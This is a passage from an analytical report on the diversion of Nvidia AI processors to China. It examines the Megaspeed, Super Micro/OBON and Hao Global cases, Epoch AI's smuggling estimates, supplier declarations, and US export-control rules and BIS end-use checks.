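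The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) dates the check to 24 June. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the companies it was investigating had exported their servers through Singapore to Malaysia. If the check took place at Megaspeed's Singapore premises, the agents could question staff and examine papers, but they would have had to go to Malaysia or Indonesia to count machines. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had made false declarations about the servers. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, and want to know whether the servers left Malaysia.

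Purchases continued while officials were investigating. Senator Cotton's office (2025) wrote in an October letter that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down that summer. But shipping records later showed that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware, mostly with Blackwell chips, reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. At the average price of the earlier imports, that would be about 24,000 processors. The value is close to that of the GB300 order, so these may be the same machines. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued. Any inventory now has to start from a total above 136,000.

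On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, citing a risk of diversion. The listing restricts future exports but does not establish that the earlier contracts were illegal. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

### A much larger allegation

In November 2026 The Information alleged that Huang had helped move at least 240,000 Nvidia processors, worth about $7.5 billion, to China since 2023. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that $4.6 billion of this went through Megaspeed and $2 billion through Speedmatrix, with further purchases by Shanghai Century Litong, a Chinese company linked to Huang's sister.

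The total is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figures. The $4.6 billion covers everything Megaspeed is known to have imported by late 2025. If all of that went to China, it would include the 86,000 processors that Nvidia catalogued in Southeast Asia. The $2 billion may already be included in the $4.6 billion, because Speedmatrix is the subsidiary that imports Megaspeed's servers into Malaysia. The Information described the chips as mostly H100s and H200s, but more than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwells. The 240,000 might be a fair estimate of what Huang's network bought, but the published evidence does not show that all of those chips reached China.

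The Dell servers that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai do not explain Megaspeed's gap either, because their first known buyer was Aperia.

### The replies from Megaspeed and Malaysia

Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and found no evidence of one. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle the question if the firm published serial numbers for Nvidia to compare with its sales records. A total without serial numbers, from a law firm that Megaspeed pays, would be much weaker evidence.

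Malaysia's trade ministry disputed Megaspeed's account of the inspections, saying that it had never cleared the company and that its visits to the data centres were routine, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). Three days earlier, the trade minister had said that his ministry had seen no evidence against Speedmatrix and had not opened an investigation. The ministry is now working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips left the country. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether the country is being used as a transit hub, but that the home minister did not say whether either company was a target.

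The customs check may produce little evidence for the period that matters most. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and it has required one to re-export them only since July 2025. Megaspeed made most of its purchases before mid-May. An exporter shipping chips out of Malaysia in May or June would have needed only an ordinary customs declaration and could have described the chips as computer parts.

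### Checking a purchase against the power supply

Outsiders can look at electricity to test whether a buyer could have installed its processors. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that servers sold to a Bangkok company went on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* names the buyer as OBON, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and said it was building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 processors.

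A server with eight H100 processors draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts for each processor with its share of the other components. For 80,000 processors:

80,000 × 1.3 kW = 104,000 kW, or about 100 megawatts

Cooling would add to that, and so would the Blackwell servers, which draw more power and which Epoch AI assumes made up half the order. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating, so OBON would have needed a large part of the country's capacity. A project of that size needs land, a grid connection and construction contracts, and is hard to keep secret. Officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had no such capacity. Prosecutors similarly allege in the indictment that the buyer could neither store nor use the quantities it was ordering.

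Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, not a "red flag", and that a young company can borrow against its servers to obtain data centre space. A company may buy processors before it has anywhere to run them, and Megaspeed may have done so. But processors lose value quickly, so leaving them in boxes for a year is expensive. The electricity check therefore gives an investigator good reason to ask for the warehouse's address. If the buyer cannot give one, its growth plan does not explain where the machines are.

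In the spring of 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the company prevented smuggling partly by checking that customers had enough electricity to run the chips they bought. Allen's account appears in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

The same arithmetic is less conclusive for Megaspeed, which rents space from several data centre operators. Its 50,000 unexplained processors would need about 65 megawatts. In February 2026 the operator Bridge Data Centres told lenders that it had given another customer 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia that it had set aside for Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). The two figures may be close by coincidence. If Megaspeed was storing the processors until that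 space was ready, it then had to find another site for them.

The check misses diversion by companies that do have enough power. A data centre can have 100 megawatts available and half-empty racks, and the electricity bills that would show how much it uses are usually private. The check also assumes that the buyer meant to install the machines in its own country, but a Thai company could lawfully put some of them in Malaysia.

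### From one company to a whole country

Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China have risen sharply. In July 2025, US officials put the number at about 25,000, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Companies in western China were then planning data centres for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and people familiar with the US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle so many. Officials now believe China has obtained more than that, according to Engadget.

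The formula can't be applied to all of China because nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how much hardware went in. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, published in April 2026, instead rests on two kinds of evidence. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a Blackwell counts for more than an older processor.

The first kind of evidence concerns chips leaving legitimate sales channels. Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, with a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. A simplified version of that calculation is:

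smuggled total = alleged units × share accurately reported ÷ share detected

Epoch AI's middle value for the share accurately reported is 80 percent. The table uses it with different detection rates.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 10% | 2,256,000 |

The estimated total varies eightfold depending on the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI chose a middle value of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its main text gives a likely range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note to that text gives 10 to 60 percent. With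 a 60 percent ceiling, the smallest total in the table would be 376,000.

The full model's median for this evidence is 530,000, lower than the 902,000 in the table because the model also discounts individual cases. It assumes that 50% to 100% of the Super Micro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained processors reached China. Using the midpoints of both ranges reduces the alleged total to about 191,000, and the simple formula then gives about 610,000.

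Those two cases make up 89 percent of the alleged total, and no court has found either allegation true. Megaspeed contributes 111,000 H100-equivalents. If its census found every processor, the simple formula's estimate at 25 percent detection would fall from 902,000 to about 547,000. One company's incomplete inventory would have added 355,000 to the national figure, because the formula assumes that each detected case represents several undetected ones.

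The other kind of evidence comes from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. To estimate the number of chips sold in 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

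For 2025, Epoch AI allowed for much larger sellers during the three months when the United States was blocking Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia processors reached China in that period, at about $489,000 a rack, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. At that price, $1 billion buys about 2,000 racks, or 16,000 chips at eight per rack, whereas Epoch AI converts the same sum into about 24,000 chips. Converting money into chips requires a guess about the mix of models, which adds to the uncertainty.

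Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine this evidence. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible totals. The evidence from the Chinese market gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the draws from both kinds of evidence, with more weight on the indictments and reports of diversion. This produced the median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

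Averaging the two calculations narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are independent. They are partly independent, because the calculations draw on some different sources, such as a court case in Texas and a seller in Shenzhen. However, five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the evidence from the Chinese market, and both calculations rely heavily on the same few newspapers, so the interval is probably too narrow.

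Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips. In April 2025 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, projected the trade through 2025, starting from their figure. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 percent intervals for computing capacity.

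| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Over the two years combined, Epoch AI's estimate is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47 percent higher in computing capacity, so much of the disagreement is about which chip models reached China. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, partly because of the unexplained processors at Megaspeed, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

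The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method for the Chinese market and some of its ranges from CNAS. If reporters in 2024 misjudged how much a typical seller handled, all three totals are wrong in the same direction.

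## Supplier declarations and how far they can be tested

Much of the evidence about AI hardware comes from companies' own accounts, as Megaspeed's promised census of its processors will. A supplier declaration is a company's signed statement about the origin, content or destination of goods. Declarations are cheap and can cover small parts that nobody would pay a laboratory to open, but the company that signs often knows only what its own supplier has told it.

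### How a declaration reaches the buyer

Besides its processors, an AI server contains hundreds of small chips for jobs such as regulating power and controlling fans. If a customer asks the server's brand whether any of them came from a particular foundry, the brand asks the contract manufacturer that built the boards, the manufacturer asks the distributor that sold it the chips, and the distributor asks the designer. The designer knows the answer because it ordered the wafers. The answer is then passed back up the chain, with each company signing a new declaration based on the one it received. Companies collect declarations about conflict minerals in a similar way.

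The customer receives a document from the brand, although only the chip's designer knew first-hand which foundry made the chip. If the distributor never replies, the brand has to record that chip's foundry as unknown. With even one such chip, the brand cannot say that the server contains nothing from the foundry in question.

A complete answer is hard to get because a server has so many parts. Suppose it has 300 different chips, and the brand has a 99 percent chance of getting a usable answer about each one. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per chip, it is still only 74 percent. In practice one designer may supply dozens of the chips, which makes a complete set more likely than this, but one silent designer then leaves dozens of gaps.

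A company under pressure to reply can write that, to the best of its knowledge, the product contains no such chips. That statement is true even if the company asked nobody. To use the declaration as evidence, a buyer therefore needs to know whom the signer asked and how many answered.

### What American companies knew in 2024

In January 2024 BIS sent American companies a survey about mature chips, the older and cheaper kind that servers contain alongside their AI processors, and it published the results that December. The 97 respondents that build chips into their products had combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion a year, and their products contained about $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world sales in 2023. Of these companies, 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China, 38 percent said that some products did,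 and 17 percent could say that none did.

The respondents mainly explained that sellers of products containing chips generally do not tell buyers which foundry made the chips. Many companies bought through distributors and did not deal directly with the chip's designer. Even those that knew the designer often could not tell whether it had made the chip itself or hired a foundry. One company added that its own systems might have no place to record details such as the manufacturing process. Only one of the stated reasons, that suppliers may treat component details as proprietary, describes a refusal to share information. The respondents had never received the information, so an auditor visiting them would have learned little more.

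The survey data can also be used to test the answers of the 17 percent who said "none". BIS estimated that PRC-based foundries made 2.8 percent of the chips in the respondents' products. If each chip independently had a 2.8 percent chance of coming from such a foundry, a product with 100 chips would have about a 6 percent chance of containing none. For the average car in the survey, which had more than 1,700 chips, the chance would be practically zero. A "none" is therefore believable for a simple product, or for a company that can show how it avoids chips from PRC-based foundries, but otherwise it needs more explanation.

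The 2.8 percent is built from respondents' estimates, and three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the Chinese-made chips. BIS was somewhat reassured that companies unsure about their chips reported a similar share by value (1.1 percent) to companies with full confidence (1.6 percent) or fairly high confidence (0.7 percent). This suggests that the uncertain companies are not hiding an enormous quantity, but it does not help a buyer who cannot accept even one chip from the wrong foundry.

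### The US ban on buying from three Chinese chipmakers

The American government will soon become such a buyer. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of a 2022 defence law will bar federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from three Chinese makers or their subsidiaries and affiliates. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* names the three as the foundry SMIC and the memory makers ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). The ban also covers other companies if US officials formally find that they have ties to the government of a country of concern.

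The FAR Council (2026), which writes the federal government's purchasing rules, published a proposal in February for applying the ban and took comments until 20 April. Under the proposal, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" before bidding. It could check a Commerce Department website, search the websites of suppliers and manufacturers, or use supply-chain mapping software. If it still could not tell whether its products contained banned chips, it would have to ask its suppliers. It would then certify that it had made the inquiry and was not offering products with banned chips.

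A bidder that found a banned chip would have to disclose what it knew so that the agency could consider an exception or waiver. Once it had a contract, it would have 72 hours to report any banned chip it found, suspected or heard about from someone else. Prime contractors would have to include the same clause in their electronics subcontracts, which would extend the duty to ask down the supply chain.

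The exceptions would be broad at first. Agencies could keep equipment they already had and go on buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until 23 December 2028, and agency heads could grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The ban would cover small purchases, but it would exclude most commercial services other than information technology and telecommunications. The council put the cost at $530 million in the first year and about $1.9 billion over ten years.

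Without inspection, an inquiry can find what companies in the chain have recorded and are willing to share. This should work better for CXMT and YMTC, which sell memory under their own names, than for SMIC, whose customers put their own names on the chips. Nearly all the Chinese-made chips in the BIS survey came from American or European designers, so a search by brand would have led to a Western company. Knowing that a chip was made in China is not enough to identify SMIC as its maker either. SMIC and the Hua Hong group together made 78 percent of the chips that American suppliers ordered from PRC-based foundries, but Hua Hong is not one of the three named makers. Respondents could identify the foundry in only 23 percent of cases where they knew or expected a defence product to contain Chinese-made chips.

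A company could make a reasonable inquiry, sign an honest certificate and still deliver a server containing an SMIC chip. The certificate is better evidence of the company's effort than of the server's contents, and its value depends on how many suppliers replied to the inquiry.

The Commerce Department is considering a public list of organisations that have certified their products free of banned chips, which could make the declarations more reliable. Contractors could rely on the list unless they had reason to doubt an entry. If chip designers joined, a server brand could look up each designer without going through distributors. The brand would still be relying on the designer's word, but the designer knows which foundry it pays.

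The proposal also protects a bidder from civil liability if it discloses a banned chip in a product that another company made. For the bidder's own products, the protection requires both disclosure and a documented effort to find and remove such chips. Without this protection, a company would have good reason not to look. A laboratory or competitor could also trigger the 72-hour duty by opening a product, identifying an SMIC die and notifying the contractor, which would then have to tell the government.

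### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry knows who made a chip without a declaration, but it also needs to know how powerful the finished product will be, because American export controls depend on performance. Until 2025, foundries relied largely on what their customers told them, though the combination of HBM with more than 50 billion transistors served as a warning sign.

In a January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why this was too weak. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits. A customer can order a die just below the warning level and have another company package it into something stronger. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. TSMC's dealings with Sophgo had also shown that a customer's account of its own chip could not establish who would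 use it.

The rule starts from the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows for certain. If a logic chip uses a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, the foundry and the packager must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip and comply with the licence requirements for such chips, unless they can prove otherwise. This is called a rebuttable presumption.

The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

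1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS vets approved designers individually, looking at their export record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips. Its first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Authorised designers need only have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of US partner countries, have no parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to supply information through the foundry.
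2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package is below a set number of transistors.
3. A packager on an approved list, originally 24 companies, makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, so leaving out HBM makes no difference to the limit in 2026. The foundry or packager calculates the number from the size of each die:

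approximate transistor count = transistors that the process can fit per square millimetre × die area

It then adds up the transistor counts of all the dies in the package. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27 billion transistors and passes. Two 200-square-millimetre dies in one package count as 36 billion and fail, although each would pass alone.

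A transistor count calculated from the process and die area is much easier to verify than a claim about performance. The foundry knows both from its own production, and the packager knows how many dies it has put in the package. A teardown laboratory could repeat the calculation by measuring the die and identifying the process from a cross-section. The calculation doesn't rely on what the customer says about the transistors, because it uses the number that could fit rather than the number in the design.

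Status as an authorised designer rests on weaker evidence, so BIS requires foundries to report on these customers every quarter. Each report includes the designer's name and address, a completed customer-vetting form, and the name and quantity of each restricted or presumptively restricted chip sold. The form covers warning signs such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a party that seems to be overpaying. BIS can compare the quantities with export filings or a later teardown. But the reports come from the foundry, and much of the form concerns facts that only the customer knows.

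Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. After that, only applicants would count as authorised, and their status would last 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). This gave BIS more time to process applications, but it also let designers qualify without individual vetting for more than eight months longer.

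### Industry's objections and the November 2026 changes

In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, objected that the foundry needs the approved packager's attestation before it ships the wafers. The packager has not yet made the chip at that point, so it can attest only to the design it plans to build. The association wanted BIS to drop the requirement when a foundry ships to an approved packager. The objection is sound as far as the evidence goes, because an attestation about a planned chip doesn't establish what was built unless someone checks the finished one. But dropping the attestation would leave no statement at all, and adding a second one after packaging would answer the objection better.

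The association also argued that the rule caught many harmless chips, and asked for an exemption below 10 billion transistors. Transistor density supports the complaint. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a single die would need about 1,000 square millimetres to hold 30 billion, and lithography machines cannot print one larger than about 860. Every ordinary single-die 16-nanometre chip is therefore below the 30-billion limit, but its maker still had to obtain an attestation or use a vetted designer.

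Other requests concerned test chips and prototype wafers that several customers share, with a few hundred dies for each design. As a fallback, the association proposed an exemption capped at 600 bare dies or 10 wafers for each end user per production run. That is far below the two million or more dies that Huawei allegedly obtained, although a customer could order further runs. The association also asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help keep manufacturing uniform. Excluding them would make the count depend on design details that are harder to verify from outside.

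CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, agreed that the foundry rule reached further than the industry had expected. It also expressed doubt that BIS had the capacity to enforce the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme the Biden administration issued the same month.

For more than a year it was also unclear whether the foundry rule still had legal force. The rule required foundries to presume that advanced chips were restricted, but that presumption took effect through a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it was free to ship advanced dies to an unvetted designer outside China, even if it had to presume they were restricted.

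In a letter of 6 August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to settle the matter, either through guidance or by adding a separate licence requirement to its rules. He also wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule throughout. The dispute was therefore mostly about what BIS could enforce if a foundry stopped complying.

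The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a separate new provision requires a licence for a restricted advanced chip, whatever the destination, if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

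The same rule stopped foundries and packagers from vouching for some customers' chips. The restriction applies to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, a country for which exporters of AI chips need a licence, including the five countries added in November. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) summarises the change as applying to every designer, but the rule's own summary limits it to those countries.

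| Who vouches for the chip | Basis | Designers tied to the listed countries, since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, by approving the designer | Vetting of the company | Open, except to companies tied to China, Macau or another embargoed country |
| The designer, as an authorised company | Headquarters, ownership and quarterly reports | Open only if the headquarters is in Taiwan or a partner country |
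| The foundry, if it packages the chip | Transistor count | Closed |
| An approved packager | Transistor count | Closed |

Chinese designers could never become approved or authorised, so they needed an attestation from a foundry or an approved packager to have smaller advanced chips made without a licence. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC will now halt some of their orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain US licences, which leaves them mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held back chips for non-Chinese designers while it reviewed compliance. A source told Nikkei that this affected smartphone and self-driving chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that Israeli designers cannot become authorised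 and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

For these customers, BIS has replaced a measurable fact about the chip with a fact about the company. This protects against miscounts by a foundry or packager, but it relies more on the designer's statement about its own ownership. A false statement could let a front company qualify as authorised, whatever its chips can do. Investigators can check such statements against company registers, though Megaspeed's history shows how hard it can be to find out who is behind the registered owner.

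### Hao Global's false end users

Sellers of finished AI hardware rely on a different declaration, the buyer's statement of who will use it. In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

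The Wire China reconstructed two of the orders from court documents. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight processors, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Within weeks, the logistics company's records contradicted what Hsu had told Lenovo.

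Payment records helped expose the other statement. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, and said that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The matching amounts and close dates suggest that Fortune Global supplied the money. Such a transfer does not prove where goods will go, because a Hong Kong company could lawfully finance a Thai project, but in this case the guilty plea confirms that the statement was false. In February BIS agents stopped the first shipment of this order in Atlanta.

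Prosecutors allege that workers at warehouses around New York then began covering Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the boards as generic parts. After BIS agents quietly removed some boards from a New Jersey warehouse in May, the group believed they had been stolen, and a person linked to Fortune Global offered $1 million to get them back. Such an offer is better evidence of the real customer than anything on the order form, because it is how an owner would behave. Two other men charged over the scheme, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty by early 2026.

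Lenovo had neither the bank records nor the flight records when it took the orders. It told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part. The buyer had not obviously overpaid either. At eight processors a board, both orders work out at about $23,000 a processor. But Lenovo could have asked the Thai company whether it expected 2,400 processors and where it would run them. That check would have failed only if the company was part of the scheme or the contact details were false.

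Outsiders could not have done as much, because they cannot see air cargo lists or export filings. The Wire China used public records to examine who was behind Fortune Global. The company's website had been set up with an email address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, and one of its suppliers had described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Those records connected the buyer to mainland China, but they could not show that the boards had gone there.

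### Which statements outsiders can check

Whether a declaration can be tested depends on whether an independent record of the same fact exists, and on who holds it.

| Statement | Evidence that could contradict it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular foundry made this chip | Cross-section of the die | Anyone with a sample |
| The package is below 30 billion transistors | Die area and process | Anyone with a finished chip |
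| The designer has no Chinese parent | Company registers, annual reports | Anyone, unless the owner hides behind a nominee |
| The server contains no SMIC chips | Designers' wafer orders | Designers; a laboratory only by opening chips one at a time |
| The end user is a company in Thailand | That company's reply, flight and bank records | Anyone can ask the company; officials can get the records |
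| The signer made a reasonable inquiry | Letters to suppliers and their replies | The signer, and officials who can demand them |
| The buyer will not resell the machines | Nothing yet | An inspector, after delivery |

Outside evidence is much better at disproving a declaration than at confirming it. One SMIC die in one server refutes a supplier's claim that it uses none, but finding none in a few servers confirms little about the rest, as with the Ascend teardowns. The most specific declarations, such as a named foundry for a named part number, are therefore the most useful to investigators, because a single sample can disprove them.

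Several declarations count as independent evidence only if their signers learned the fact separately. If a brand, an assembler and a distributor all name the same foundry because the designer told the distributor, the buyer has only one source. A foundry's quarterly report and a packager's count of the dies it received are independent because each company counts the goods itself, so a false figure would have to appear in both to go unnoticed.

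When a buyer promises to keep 300 baseboards in Thailand, the seller can check at signing that the data centre exists and has enough power, but not whether the buyer will keep the promise. Someone has to go back later and look for the boards.

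## Official inspections and remote location checks

Officers of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually carry out the in-person checks on American goods under export control. These visits, called end-use checks, are meant to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be. BIS can make one before it decides on a licence, to learn whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to look for the goods themselves. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for each pre-shipment check.

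### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus, describes a five-step inspection procedure. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and submit their choices for approval. They then notify the foreign government, the company, or both, and an officer arranges a date through the US embassy. BIS has no police powers abroad, so the officer needs the company's consent to enter and, in many countries, the government's too.

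Officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the visits in fiscal 2025, and other US personnel made the rest. The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods listed in the export record, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence. For AI servers, the officer compares the serial numbers on the machines with those of the servers the exporter shipped. The officer writes a report and recommends one of three ratings. A specialist records the result, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

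The watchdog counted the ratings for 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The company is using the goods as the licence and rules require | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | Signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because the company did not cooperate or the officer could not find it | 94 | 14% |

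Among checks that did not end in a favourable rating, more than twice as many were inconclusive as found signs of a violation. These shares do not represent exports in general, because BIS had picked the shipments as risky. They may not represent risky exports well either. One specialist searched the previous 12 months of transactions and another searched the previous five years, and most of those interviewed did not know about or did not use the agency's own guide to choosing targets. The watchdog also found that supervisors had not received the evidence officers collected during inspections, so a favourable rating could be based on an officer's summary that nobody had compared with the photographs.

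### How many visits BIS can make

BIS had 11 officers abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a bill reproduced on congress.wiki. Axios (2025) reported that the agency's head gave the number as 12 when he asked for more money that June. If 12 officers made 88 percent of the year's checks, each averaged about 135 visits, often in several countries. That is about one visit every two working days, which leaves little time to open crates.

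The agency has since grown. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq. BIS asked for $450 million in total, up from $235 million in fiscal 2026, but it may not get the full amount. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) shows that the agency sought about $239 million for its defence-related work alone, and its whole budget for fiscal 2026 came in below that.

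In fiscal 2024, BIS selected about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery (174 of 1.79 million), according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the share of sensitive shipments checked must be higher, but the audit does not include that figure.

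Approval did not guarantee that a check was carried out. Of the 642 checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open months or years later. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of them. In 13 of the other 76, the results were unsatisfactory, but staff had not put the Chinese companies on a watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the watchdog and accepted its recommendations. An investigator who reads that BIS has approved a check of a data centre still needs the date of the visit and the rating to know whether the check took place and what the result was.

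### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution over AI servers shows what can go wrong during an inspection. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer, which allegedly sent them on to China without a licence.

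The indictment does not name the buyer. Press reports identify it as OBON, a Thai company that ordered more servers than it was known to have the electricity to run. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says the servers reportedly went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Servers worth at least $510 million, a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

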